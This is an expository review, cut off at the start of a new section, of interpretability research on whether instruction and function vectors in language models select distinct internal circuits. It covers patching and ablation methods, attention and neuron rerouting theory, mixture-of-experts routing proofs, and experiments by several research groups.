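# Instruction vectors as circuit selectors in language models: the evidence, and how variation between prompts limits it

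## What it means for a task representation to select a circuit

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Its prediction for a given input depends on the instruction that precedes it. For example, "tall" should lead to "taller" after "state the comparative" and to "short" after "state the antonym". The network's weights are identical in both cases, so the difference must lie in the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such computations, want to know where those numbers first encode the task and how the rest of the network uses them.

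In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, a study of the open OLMo-2 models, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) propose that the model condenses the instruction into a compact internal state, which then determines which parts of the network process the query. They call such states "circuit selectors". Two of their tasks apply the two instructions above to the same adjectives. If the proposal holds, researchers could check at one place in the network whether a model has registered an instruction. The proposal also bears on attempts to edit a model, or make it safer, by altering one circuit. Li and Subramani (2026) observe in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that such attempts assume circuits are modular.

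### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that all the layers use to pass information and that does no processing of its own.

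Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information between token positions. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, a head can fetch information from the position of "tall" or from the end of the instruction. For the token at position i, a head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j, and W_O W_V is a fixed matrix that the model learned in training. Where a head attends (A) is thus separable from what it copies (W_O W_V). The shares in A depend on what the stream contains, so a vector that enters the stream early can change where a later head attends.

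The other kind of component is the MLP block, the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each position separately. An MLP block might turn a vector that encodes "tall" and "opposite" into one that encodes "short". After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The difference between the logits of "short" and "taller" is a convenient measure of which task the model is doing.

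All components add to a shared stream, so any one of them can affect any later one, and the graph of possible connections is dense. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 80,581 connections in Pythia-1.4b, a fairly small model. A circuit is a small subgraph of these components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues define it operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, and they acknowledge that this makes the circuit depend on the method used to find it. Two methods can return different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model.

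### Patching, ablation and overlap

Most of the evidence comes from interventions on a running model. In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal state from one run into another and sees how the output changes. Applied to "tall", the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe goes like this:

1. Run the model on the antonym instruction followed by "tall", and save its internal states.
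2. Run it on the comparative instruction followed by "tall", and note how strongly it favours "taller".
3. Repeat the comparative run, but overwrite one state, say the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, with its counterpart from the antonym run.

If the output now moves towards "short", the copied state carried information about the task. The choice of prompts limits what patching between them can reveal. Both contain "tall", so patching will not reveal a head that fetches "tall" in the same way for both tasks.

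Copying the antonym state into a run without the antonym instruction tests whether the state is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying a state from another run into the antonym run tests whether the behaviour depends on the original state. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show how the two tests can give different results. If an output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but damaging A alone breaks the output. If either component is enough, restoring A works, but damaging it has no visible effect because B still produces the output. A finer technique, path patching, tests a single connection by letting the copied state reach only one chosen later component.

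Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. To judge a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the chosen measure of behaviour, averaged over prompts; M is the full model, C the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ the model with every component ablated. If the logit gap in favour of "short" is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 0.75. The score depends on how one ablates: *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists, among other choices, whether to remove whole components or single connections, and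 whether to do so at all token positions or only some. It also has a limit that *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) spells out. High faithfulness shows how much performance the circuit can support, which may be more than the intact model draws from it, since other components can compensate when the circuit is gone.

The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of elements they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no elements in common to 1 for identical circuits. If an antonym circuit and a comparative circuit each had ten components and shared six, their overlap would be 6/14, or about 0.43.

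### The selector claim

A task representation is any internal state that specifies which task the model should perform, whatever the query. One well-studied kind is the function vector, which is computed by averaging the output of each of a few attention heads over prompts for one task, then summing the averages. For example, if a researcher extracts a vector from prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow" and adds it to the residual stream of the bare prompt "good:", the model answers "bad" (adapted from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, 2026). Bigoulaeva and colleagues use the term "instruction vector" for the residual stream at the last token of an instruction, usually at several layers together.

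A task representation selects a circuit if changing it, while the query stays fixed, changes which later components and connections compute the answer. For example, the query might stay "tall" while the task representation changes from comparative to antonym. A change in the answer from "taller" to "short" doesn't by itself show that the model used a different circuit, because the same heads and blocks could have produced both answers from different activation values.

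Bayat Makou and colleagues designed an artificial task that shows what unambiguous selection would look like. They trained small transformers on prompts that contain a cue token. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the query in the prompt and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a mapping memorised in training. Changing the cue therefore changes the kind of computation required, from a search through the context to a lookup in the weights. The difference between comparatives and antonyms is less clear, because both require the model to retrieve a word related to "tall", and a single mechanism might do either.

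The answer may also depend on the size of the unit. Two tasks can use the same MLP block but different neurons inside it, so their route is the same at the level of blocks and different at the level of neurons. The models Li and Subramani study have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Bigoulaeva and colleagues use the activity of attention heads as a proxy for circuit structure, so their version of the claim is about the coarser scale.

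### Three weaker claims

A vector can change an answer without selecting a circuit, and at least three other accounts compete with the selector claim.

**The vector may only raise the scores of certain answer words.** The word "tall" makes "taller", "short" and "building" plausible continuations. A vector that raised the logits of words ending in "-er" could then make "taller" the top answer without using a comparative circuit. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) examines the limiting case, a trained vector added at the last layer, which can only act on the output scores because no later layer processes it. The same explanation may apply to task representations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that when researchers pass such vectors through the model's output layer, the top words often belong to the task's set of answers.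 Researchers can test the explanation directly by adding the vector at the very end of the network. If it works as well there as it does early on, the later layers contribute nothing to its effect.

**The vector supplies a parameter to one shared circuit.** A circuit could take a word and a relation and return the related word. The task representation would supply the relation, such as "comparative" or "opposite", and the same heads and blocks would compute the answer whichever relation it is. The circuit does compute from the task representation, but from outside this can look very much like selection. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) propose a demanding test of whether a model computes from an edited state. They write a new value into the state, vary the operation that comes next, and check whether the result is what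 that operation would give for the new value. A vector could pass this test without being a selector, since one circuit can apply one rule to many values.

**The vector strengthens a circuit already in use.** Even without an instruction, some components may weakly promote "short" after "tall", and the task representation may only amplify them. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, describes the same alternatives for models that infer a task from examples. As examples accumulate, the circuit could change, with new heads joining, whole stages switching on or early heads falling out of use, or the same heads could contribute more. Amplification is easy to mistake for the recruitment of new heads, because methods for finding circuits keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and a head that doubles its contribution can cross that threshold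 and appear to be new. Amplification can also be how a task representation selects a circuit, if the antonym instruction strengthens one set of components and the comparative instruction strengthens another.

### Four things to test

The full claim has four parts, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

The representation has to be compact, meaning that a few states at a few places contain the task information the model needs. Researchers test this by patching small sets of positions and layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, for example, save the states at the end of the instruction, then run the model on the query with a filler token in place of the instruction, and insert the saved states at the filler. If this restores the answer, the model no longer needed the words of the instruction once those states existed. A compact representation is little evidence that the later computation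 is concentrated in a few components. Shih and colleagues distinguish the size of a stored variable from the concentration of the computation that uses it, since a variable can occupy one or two directions in the residual stream while many connections contribute to updating it.

The task representation must also causally affect the model's behaviour. Patching it in should produce the requested behaviour, and removing or corrupting it should disrupt that behaviour. Passing one test does not imply passing the other, for the reasons Heimersheim and Nanda give. Decoding the task from a state is insufficient, because a simple classifier may be able to read "antonym" off a state that no later component uses.

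Unlike the weaker accounts, the selector account requires the task representation to change the route that later computation takes. Researchers can look for this change in three ways. They can trace paths from the end of the instruction to the answer under each task and compare the heads along them. They can ablate later components and look for selective damage, where removing one set harms antonyms and spares comparatives, and removing another does the reverse. Or they can extract a circuit for each task and compare the two. For this last method, Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that a difference in structure is not enough, and that one must also run each circuit on the other condition's prompts. If the circuits are interchangeable there, the difference in structure need not reflect a difference in mechanism.

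All three have a further problem when the prompts contain different instructions. Later heads can attend directly to the words of the instruction, so the compact state at the end of the instruction might not be what causes a difference in route. A more direct experiment patches only that state and then traces the route.

Finally, a task representation should select the same route however the prompt states the task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues do not include this in their definition, but without it the state might represent a particular phrasing rather than the task. "State the antonym", "give the opposite" and a list of examples such as "hot: cold" should all send "tall" through the same later components. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable experiment. It takes a circuit found on one version of a task, measures its faithfulness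 on prompts from a second version, and compares that score with the score of the circuit found on the second version. A shortfall counts as a failure only if it exceeds the variation from resampling the prompts, and only failure in both directions counts as a sign that the two versions may rely on distinct mechanisms. The second condition is sensible because failure in one direction could mean merely that one circuit is a less complete copy of the other.

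## How a vector can route computation: theory and small models

Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change which later components contribute to the answer. A transformer's two main nonlinear steps are the softmax that sets a head's attention weights and the activation function inside an MLP block, and either one makes this possible. If every later step were linear, the vector would shift the output by the same amount for every query, so it couldn't select between circuits.

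### Rerouting through attention scores

A head's attention weights come from scores, one for each position it could read from. In the notation of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), the score that a head at position i gives to position j is

xᵢᵀ Ω xⱼ

where x is again the residual stream and Ω is another learned matrix. Researchers call position j's side of this product the key. The softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of them all, so that the weights add up to 1. If a vector v enters the stream at position i, the score becomes

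(xᵢ + v)ᵀ Ω xⱼ = xᵢᵀ Ω xⱼ + vᵀ Ω xⱼ

This leaves out the rescaling that real models apply to the residual stream before each component. The new term, vᵀ Ω xⱼ, generally differs from key to key.

An attention head that reads from two positions, each with a score of 1, gives each a weight of 0.5 and passes on an equal mixture of what they hold. If v adds 3 to the first score and nothing to the second, the scores become 4 and 1, and the weights become e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.95 and about 0.05. The head now passes on very little from the second position, so a later component that relied on the head for that information loses most of that input.

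If v adds 3 to both scores, the weights stay at 0.5 and 0.5, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, derive the general condition that a vector on the attending side changes a head's attention only if the term it adds to the scores varies between keys. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) works through a natural example in a model small enough to read in full. The model has to combine a "+" token with the most recent even number. The vector at "+" produces high scores for even numbers, and position information favours the latest one.

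The effect of v also depends on where it is added. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) separates changes in what a head copies from changes in where it attends, and notes that the second kind can come from the attending position or from the keys. A vector added to the keys may have no effect. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which concerns image generators, proves that a head's attention weights stay the same if all the keys it reads shift by one common vector. If the contents it copies all shift by one common vector, the head adds that vector to its output without changing the routing.

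An instruction normally reaches the model as words, and within a single layer, extra words cannot change how much attention other tokens get relative to each other. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) draws on an earlier result that inserted tokens scale all the attention weights on the original tokens by the same factor, as long as the original tokens' vectors stay the same. If a new token took half of the attention in the example above, the weights on the two old positions would each fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and remain equal. To favour one of them, an earlier layer must already have copied something about the instruction into the residual stream at the attending position or at the positions it attends to. A task representation that reroutes attention would have to be in one of those places.

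### Pushing a neuron over its threshold

A neuron in an MLP block computes w · x + b, where x is the block's input, w is the neuron's weight vector, and b is its bias, a fixed number. With ReLU, the simplest activation function, the neuron outputs zero if this sum is negative. Otherwise, it adds its output vector, scaled by the sum, to the residual stream. Suppose the sum is −1 for two neurons on the query "tall", so both are off. Adding a vector v to the input changes each neuron's sum by w · v, say by 3 for the first and 0 for the second. The first neuron's sum rises to 2, so it switches on, and the second stays off. If the first neuron promotes "short", ablating it now harms the answer, while ablating the second makes no difference. The model still uses the same block, so v has changed only which neurons within it are active.

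The vector v has the same effect on a neuron as a change to its bias. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) prove that a network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region when only its biases are adjusted. The probability of this can be made as close to 1 as desired by making the layer wide enough. This works because a very wide random layer almost certainly contains a near copy of a small network that approximates the function, and strongly negative biases can turn off the other neurons.

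They also trained such networks. One network with 32,000 hidden units used the same random weights for seven image-classification tasks, with a separate set of biases for each. On most of the tasks, it did about as well as fully trained networks. Some groups of units responded mainly to one task and others to many or all. On handwritten digits, networks that could only switch units on or off reached 91.9% accuracy, against 93.4% for networks with trained biases, so switching alone accounts for most of the performance on that task.

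A task representation has less freedom than the biases that Williams and colleagues set separately, because a vector in the residual stream shifts all the neurons of a block together, through fixed weights. Since an MLP block usually has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, the vector cannot produce most patterns of active and inactive neurons. The proof also requires far wider layers than the experiments needed, and Williams and colleagues present it as an existence result.

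### A vector that only raises the answer's score

A vector v that only raises the scores of certain answer words uses neither mechanism, because it changes no attention weights and switches on no neurons. A word's logit is roughly the dot product of the final stream with a fixed vector for that word, so v adds a fixed amount to each logit. If "taller" has a logit of 5 and "short" has a logit of 4 after "tall", a v that adds 2 to "short" makes it the top answer. After "hot", the same v would again add 2 to "short" and nothing to "cold", so it cannot find the antonym of a new query.

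A vector added at an earlier layer can have effects that depend on the query. Ding and colleagues show that a vector added to the prompt at a given depth can act through all the later blocks, whereas one added after the last block can affect only the answer's first token, and only through the final prompt token. But dependence on the query is weak evidence of rerouting, since a shared circuit could take the vector as a parameter.

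### A theorem about routing to experts

A mixture-of-experts transformer has routing built into its architecture. Each layer replaces one large MLP block with several smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts from the residual stream and sends the stream only to the highest-scoring ones. Adding v shifts the experts' scores by different amounts, as it does with keys, and if the difference is large enough, the router selects a different expert.

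Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* that a mixture-of-experts transformer can give every task its own expert. In their very simple language, a task consists of sentence templates, each with a slot for a subject and a later slot for an object, and a finite table of subject–object pairs. "The opposite of tall is short" would come from a template for antonyms and a table containing the pair (tall, short). The model has one layer with two attention heads, and its router chooses exactly one expert.

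The theorem holds for any finite collection of such tasks and any error ε above zero. It says that there is a model of this kind that sends each sentence to the expert for its task and puts more than 1 − ε of its probability on valid next words. The expert for task k needs at most

L · |T(k)| + N

neurons, where L is the length of the longest template, |T(k)| is the number of templates for that task and N is a limit on the size of its table. The expert's size therefore does not grow with the number of other tasks.

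Nandakumar and colleagues prove this by choosing the weights by hand. One head produces a vector that depends only on the template and the position in it, and the other produces a vector that depends only on the subject. The router uses only the template vector. Because the template vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can send each one to the right expert. Inside the expert, one group of neurons supplies the next word of the template and another looks up the object. With templates for antonyms and comparatives, "tall" would produce the same subject vector in both, and the template vector alone would determine which expert looks up the object. The template vector is therefore a circuit selector in the full sense. Different wordings of one task also lead to the same expert, but only because the construction assigns them to it.

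The construction works only when the words so far distinguish the tasks, a condition missing from the theorem. If the templates for two tasks both begin with "The", the model has the same information after that word in either case, so it cannot route to two different experts. It can do so only from the first word that differs, which would usually come before the answer.

A companion theorem covers an ordinary MLP block, where each task has its own small set of neurons and strongly negative biases keep the rest inactive. The proof has a gap in how the block selects the right neurons. The biases are the same for every task, so the input has to activate the right neurons, but the construction connects the look-up neurons only to the subject. If "tall" appears in two tasks' tables, the neurons for both tasks receive the same input. Connecting those neurons to the template vector as well would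 close the gap, through the same mechanism as in the two-neuron example.

Nandakumar and colleagues also trained one-layer mixture-of-experts models on sentences of this type, built from real facts. With 20 tasks and 7 experts, ordinary next-word training spread each task over several experts, with or without the usual extra loss term that balances the load between them. Tasks and experts matched clearly only when the researchers added a loss that trained the router to send each task to an assigned expert. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, at 89.6%, 90.1% and 91.2%, so a clear match made little difference to it. The experiment does not fully test the theorem, because the trained models had a 30-dimensional residual stream and the construction would use at least 200 dimensions for a collection with that many templates.

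### Swapping the task vector in a trained model

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer and then analyzed the mechanism it had learned. The model is given a sequence from one of K Markov chains and has to predict the next state. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain here has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The current state serves as the query, and the chain is the task.

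With few chains, the trained network memorises their tables and uses the sequence to work out which one applies. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit by ablating one connection between blocks at a time. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and the attention head in the second layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

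The last MLP block then predicts the next state from φ and the current state. Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector. Like the function vectors in larger models, it reflects the task much more than the particular query.

For the swap, they took a model trained on 128 chains, ran it on sequences from one chain, A, and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran the model on sequences from another chain, B, and replaced that layer's output with the saved one. The predictions closely matched those of an ideal predictor that infers the chain from A's sequence and applies that chain's table to the current state in B's sequence. The reverse swap also worked. Because the current state stayed the same, this is strong evidence that φ determines which table the model applies.

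At the level of blocks, φ does not select a circuit, because all the chains share the same final MLP block and the swap changes one of that block's inputs. Different neurons inside the block might serve different chains, but Gibson and colleagues measured the predictions, not which neurons produced them. Their result is therefore equally consistent with selection among neurons and with a shared circuit that has a variable parameter. They also found that φ encodes which chain is likely rather than the transition frequencies themselves, which suggests that φ is an index to stored tables.

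The model can store tables for an estimated maximum of about 7,000 chains. In a stripped-down version of the circuit, this limit grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of φ, up to about 100 dimensions. Removing one hidden layer from the final MLP reduced the limit tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that builds φ hardly changed it. A compact vector can thus distinguish many tasks if the later layers have the capacity to carry them out. When trained on very many chains with a φ of 100 or more dimensions, the stripped-down network also predicted well on chains it had never seen. In that case, φ must carry the transition statistics, which the same MLP applies for every chain. This is parameter passing rather than selection, because the network has no stored route for a new chain.

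The network can also solve the task without φ. When trained on more than about 94 chains, it first learns to find earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and predict from what followed them. The number of chains and the length of training determine whether the network uses this circuit or the one that uses φ, and swapping φ does not switch between them.

Shih and colleagues tested whether a model computes from an edited state, using a seven-billion-parameter language model that they had fine-tuned to write down the state of a small system after every move. They changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the system, the next state followed from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. Like the swap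 of φ, this result does not require a choice between circuits.

### From small models to large ones

Small models leave out much of what makes the question hard. Gibson and colleagues' network has only two attention blocks and two MLP blocks, and each task amounts to one table. They suggest that larger models may divide the work similarly, with early layers gathering evidence about the task and later layers acting on it, but they note that nobody has yet found the corresponding retrieval circuit in a large language model. Large models have hundreds of attention heads that could share the work or take it over from one another. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier circuit analyses in which different tasks reused heads and substantial parts of the same circuit, unlike the separate experts in the theorem.

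Vectors in large models do not always act through attention scores either. A vector added to the residual stream can also act in other ways. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores in three language models, and a vector that controls refusals lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. It lost about 45% when they removed its direct effect on the MLP blocks. Luo and colleagues instead added vectors only to the query side of the attention score, where they can work only by rerouting attention. Removing the parts of these vectors that lined up with the main differences between keys largely eliminated their effect on truthfulness.

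## Inserting a task vector into another prompt

In the small network that Gibson and colleagues trained, a vector taken from one sequence made the network apply a different table to the same current state. In 2023, two groups independently ran the corresponding experiment in large language models. They took a vector from prompts that demonstrate a task and inserted it into a prompt that doesn't. Both groups relied on in-context learning, in which a model infers the task from examples in its prompt without needing a written instruction.

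### How to make a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, start with prompts that contain several input–output pairs and a new query, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, tall:". They keep the prompts that the model answers correctly and, for each task, average each attention head's output at the last token over those prompts. Because the queries differ, averaging removes most of what is specific to any one query, such as "tall", and keeps what the prompts have in common.

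A head's average output can differ between tasks without affecting the answer. To find the heads that matter, the researchers shuffle the answers among the examples, as in "hot: slow, fast: cold, tall:". The prompt keeps its layout but no longer demonstrates the task. They run the model on this shuffled prompt, replace the output of one head, a, with its average ā from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises:

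effect(a) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, a := ā) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If "short" has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.06. Todd and colleagues average this effect over prompts and tasks and keep the heads with the highest scores. They keep 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for task t is the sum of the averages over these heads:

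vₜ = Σ āₜ

They then add vₜ to the residual stream at the last token of another prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

The heads are chosen by their average score across tasks, so the same heads supply the vector for every task and only their outputs differ. In GPT-J, most of these heads are in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. They write the task representation, but the selector claim is about the components that use it afterwards, which this procedure doesn't cover.

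### The results of 2023

Todd and colleagues concentrated on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. They added the vectors both to prompts with shuffled examples and to bare queries with no examples at all. Average accuracy rose as follows:

| Model | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
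| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries the model answers correctly when given ten intact examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Building the vector from selected heads made a large difference. When the researchers instead averaged the whole residual stream at one layer, GPT-J's accuracy without examples was only 9.5%.

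The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens in 1.5% of cases without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it. But the effect could extend beyond the task, as when the English-to-French vector sometimes made the model continue in French after translating the word.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, replaced a state instead of adding to it. Their prompts end with a query and an arrow, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They gave the model the examples with a dummy query and saved the residual stream at the final arrow at one middle layer. They then ran the model on only the real query and an arrow, and overwrote the arrow's state at that layer with the saved one. Because of the dummy query, the saved state couldn't contain the answer to the real one. Across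 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the models retained roughly 80–90% of their accuracy with examples. With neither the examples nor the inserted state, accuracy was 10–20%.

Hendel and colleagues write the model's behaviour as f(x; θ), one function that takes the query x and the task vector θ. This is close to the account in which a shared circuit takes a parameter. Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a reference to a function in a computer program, which triggers a specific procedure, so their description is closer to selection. Their experiments support both descriptions equally well, because both predict that inserting the vector will change the answer.

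In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina tested Llama-3-8B on 3,096 tasks. A single vector worked much better for some types of task than for others, and complex tasks relied on several vectors.

### Whether the vector only favours answer words

A vector that only raised the scores of certain words could explain some of these results. In the capital-city task, for example, it could raise the scores of city names, while the query determined which city the model chose.

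The best evidence against this explanation comes from tasks where the same words can be right or wrong. Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA models examples that asked for the last item of a list, then inserted the vector for the first item. The models gave the first item in 78% of cases, whereas without the vector they gave the last item in 95%. Because the first item changes from one list to the next, a fixed bonus for certain words can't produce this result.

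Todd and colleagues obtained a similar result by adding and subtracting vectors. They had vectors for copying the first item of a list, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first country. From these they built a vector for a fourth task:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the model should now answer "Paris". GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 15% with a vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% when the prompt contained ten such examples. A general preference for capital cities wouldn't explain this result, because it wouldn't favor "Paris" over "Rome". But the method often failed, and the vector for the antonym of the last item reached only 7%.

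The layer matters too. The effect of function vectors fell sharply in late layers, which a pure effect on the output scores wouldn't explain.

Todd and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They passed each vector through the model's output layer to see which words scored highest. These were plural nouns for the plural vector, past-tense verbs for the past-tense vector, words about reversal, such as "negate", for the antonym vector, and nonsense for the French vector. The researchers then built new vectors that gave the same words the same scores, and inserted them into bare queries. If the high-scoring words explained the effect, the new vectors should have worked as well as the originals.

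When the top 100 words were matched, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 44.7% to 4.8% on French. Accuracy on capital cities fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so a preference for answer words may explain much of the effect on that task. Matching the whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens brought accuracy back up to 39.6% on antonyms and 42.0% on French. This is only weak evidence that a preference for answer words explains the effect, because the residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions, so a vector that matches the original on all 50,000 scores must be nearly the same vector.

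### Steering when the answer is not readable

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tests a related prediction. If inserting a vector works by promoting an answer that the model already represents, it should work only where that answer is readable from the model's internal states. Each of Nadaf's vectors is the average residual stream at the last token over 15 prompts with examples, minus the average over 15 prompts without them, rather than a sum of attention head outputs. The study covers 12 tasks and six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each task has eight templates, such as "The opposite of tall is" and "antonym(tall) =". Nadaf tested every vector on its own template and on the other seven, which gives 4,032 pairs of different source and target templates across all tasks and models.

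Most vectors transferred well to other templates. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym accuracy was 73.8% on the vector's own template and 74.4% on the others, and plural accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.7%. But accuracy on translation into Spanish fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. Transfer between templates of different styles, such as a question and a formula, was no worse than transfer within a style.

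But nearly all of these templates state the task in words. "The opposite of tall is" already specifies the antonym task, so the vector doesn't have to supply that information. It could help by strengthening a computation the prompt has already triggered, or by making the model answer at once in the format of the examples. The vectors also worked best on tasks that the model could do unaided, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. The bare queries that Todd and colleagues used are a better test of whether a vector specifies the task.

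Nadaf looked for the answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to see which tokens that state makes most likely. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked even though the lens rarely found the answer among the top ten tokens at any layer. For capital cities in the base Llama model, accuracy with the vector reached 88%, while the lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of prompts. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation, not answers.

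This comparison is weak evidence because Nadaf applied the lens to the model without the vector, which couldn't show what the vector had added. Nadaf also applied the lens to runs with the vector, and the capital still showed up in at most 7.8% of cases. That is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 88%, because at the last layer the lens gives the model's output. The scoring probably explains much of the gap, since an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens covered only the next token. Under this scoring, a model could also pass the task of naming a word's first letter by repeating the word.

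Nadaf also passed the vectors through the output layer, a test that doesn't depend on that scoring. The vectors mostly favoured unrelated word fragments, even for past tenses, plurals and Spanish, where accuracy exceeded 90%. This supports Nadaf's conclusion that the vectors don't directly promote the answers. The result differs from what Todd and colleagues found for plurals and past tenses, perhaps because the two kinds of vector come from different places in the network.

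### Whether the vector recreates a natural state

An inserted vector could change later computation in a way the model never does by itself. Shih and colleagues tested for this with function vectors, using past tenses in a Qwen model and English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model. They started from prompts with shuffled examples and measured how much each intervention raised the score of the right answer relative to an alternative. On their scale, 1 is the gain from taking a run with correct examples and copying its last-token state at the chosen layer and every later one.

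| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the state from the correct run | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the runs | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The function vector worked only when it was far larger than the natural difference between the two runs, 77 times as large in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Part of this size comes from scaling, since Shih and colleagues chose multipliers of 15 and 10 to get a strong effect. Todd and colleagues added the vector without a multiplier.

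The failure of the copied state seems to contradict Hendel and colleagues, who recovered most of the accuracy by copying a state at one layer. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Hendel and colleagues used the layer where copying worked best, whereas Shih and colleagues used the seventh and eighth blocks, where adding the function vector worked well. The heads that write the task representation may come after those blocks. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such heads for a version of Llama 2 7B, all in layers 9 to 16. A state copied before those heads have run would contain little of what they write, and in a prompt with shuffled examples the heads would then write the wrong information. Shih and colleagues accept that the natural task state may be elsewhere or form later. Their result shows that a function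 vector added early can work without resembling the model's normal state at that layer.

The vector's effect may not be specific to its task either. In Llama, other vectors of the same size had little or negative effect. In Qwen, the function vector for a different task raised the score of the correct past tense at least as much as the past-tense vector did, while a random vector had a much smaller effect (0.175). Apparently, adding a large vector in any of several directions was enough to raise the score in Qwen.

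Shih and colleagues also changed which output word stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new mapping, but the function vector's effect didn't reverse with it. Part of the effect stayed with the original word, which looks like a preference for certain answer words. In another test, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it a little later. This removed its task-specific effect, so the vector doesn't just start a process that then continues without it. It could still be a selector, but only if later layers keep using it.

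### How many vectors can do the same job

Several recent studies suggest that many different vectors work for the same task, so finding one is weaker evidence about what the model normally uses than it would be if only one worked.

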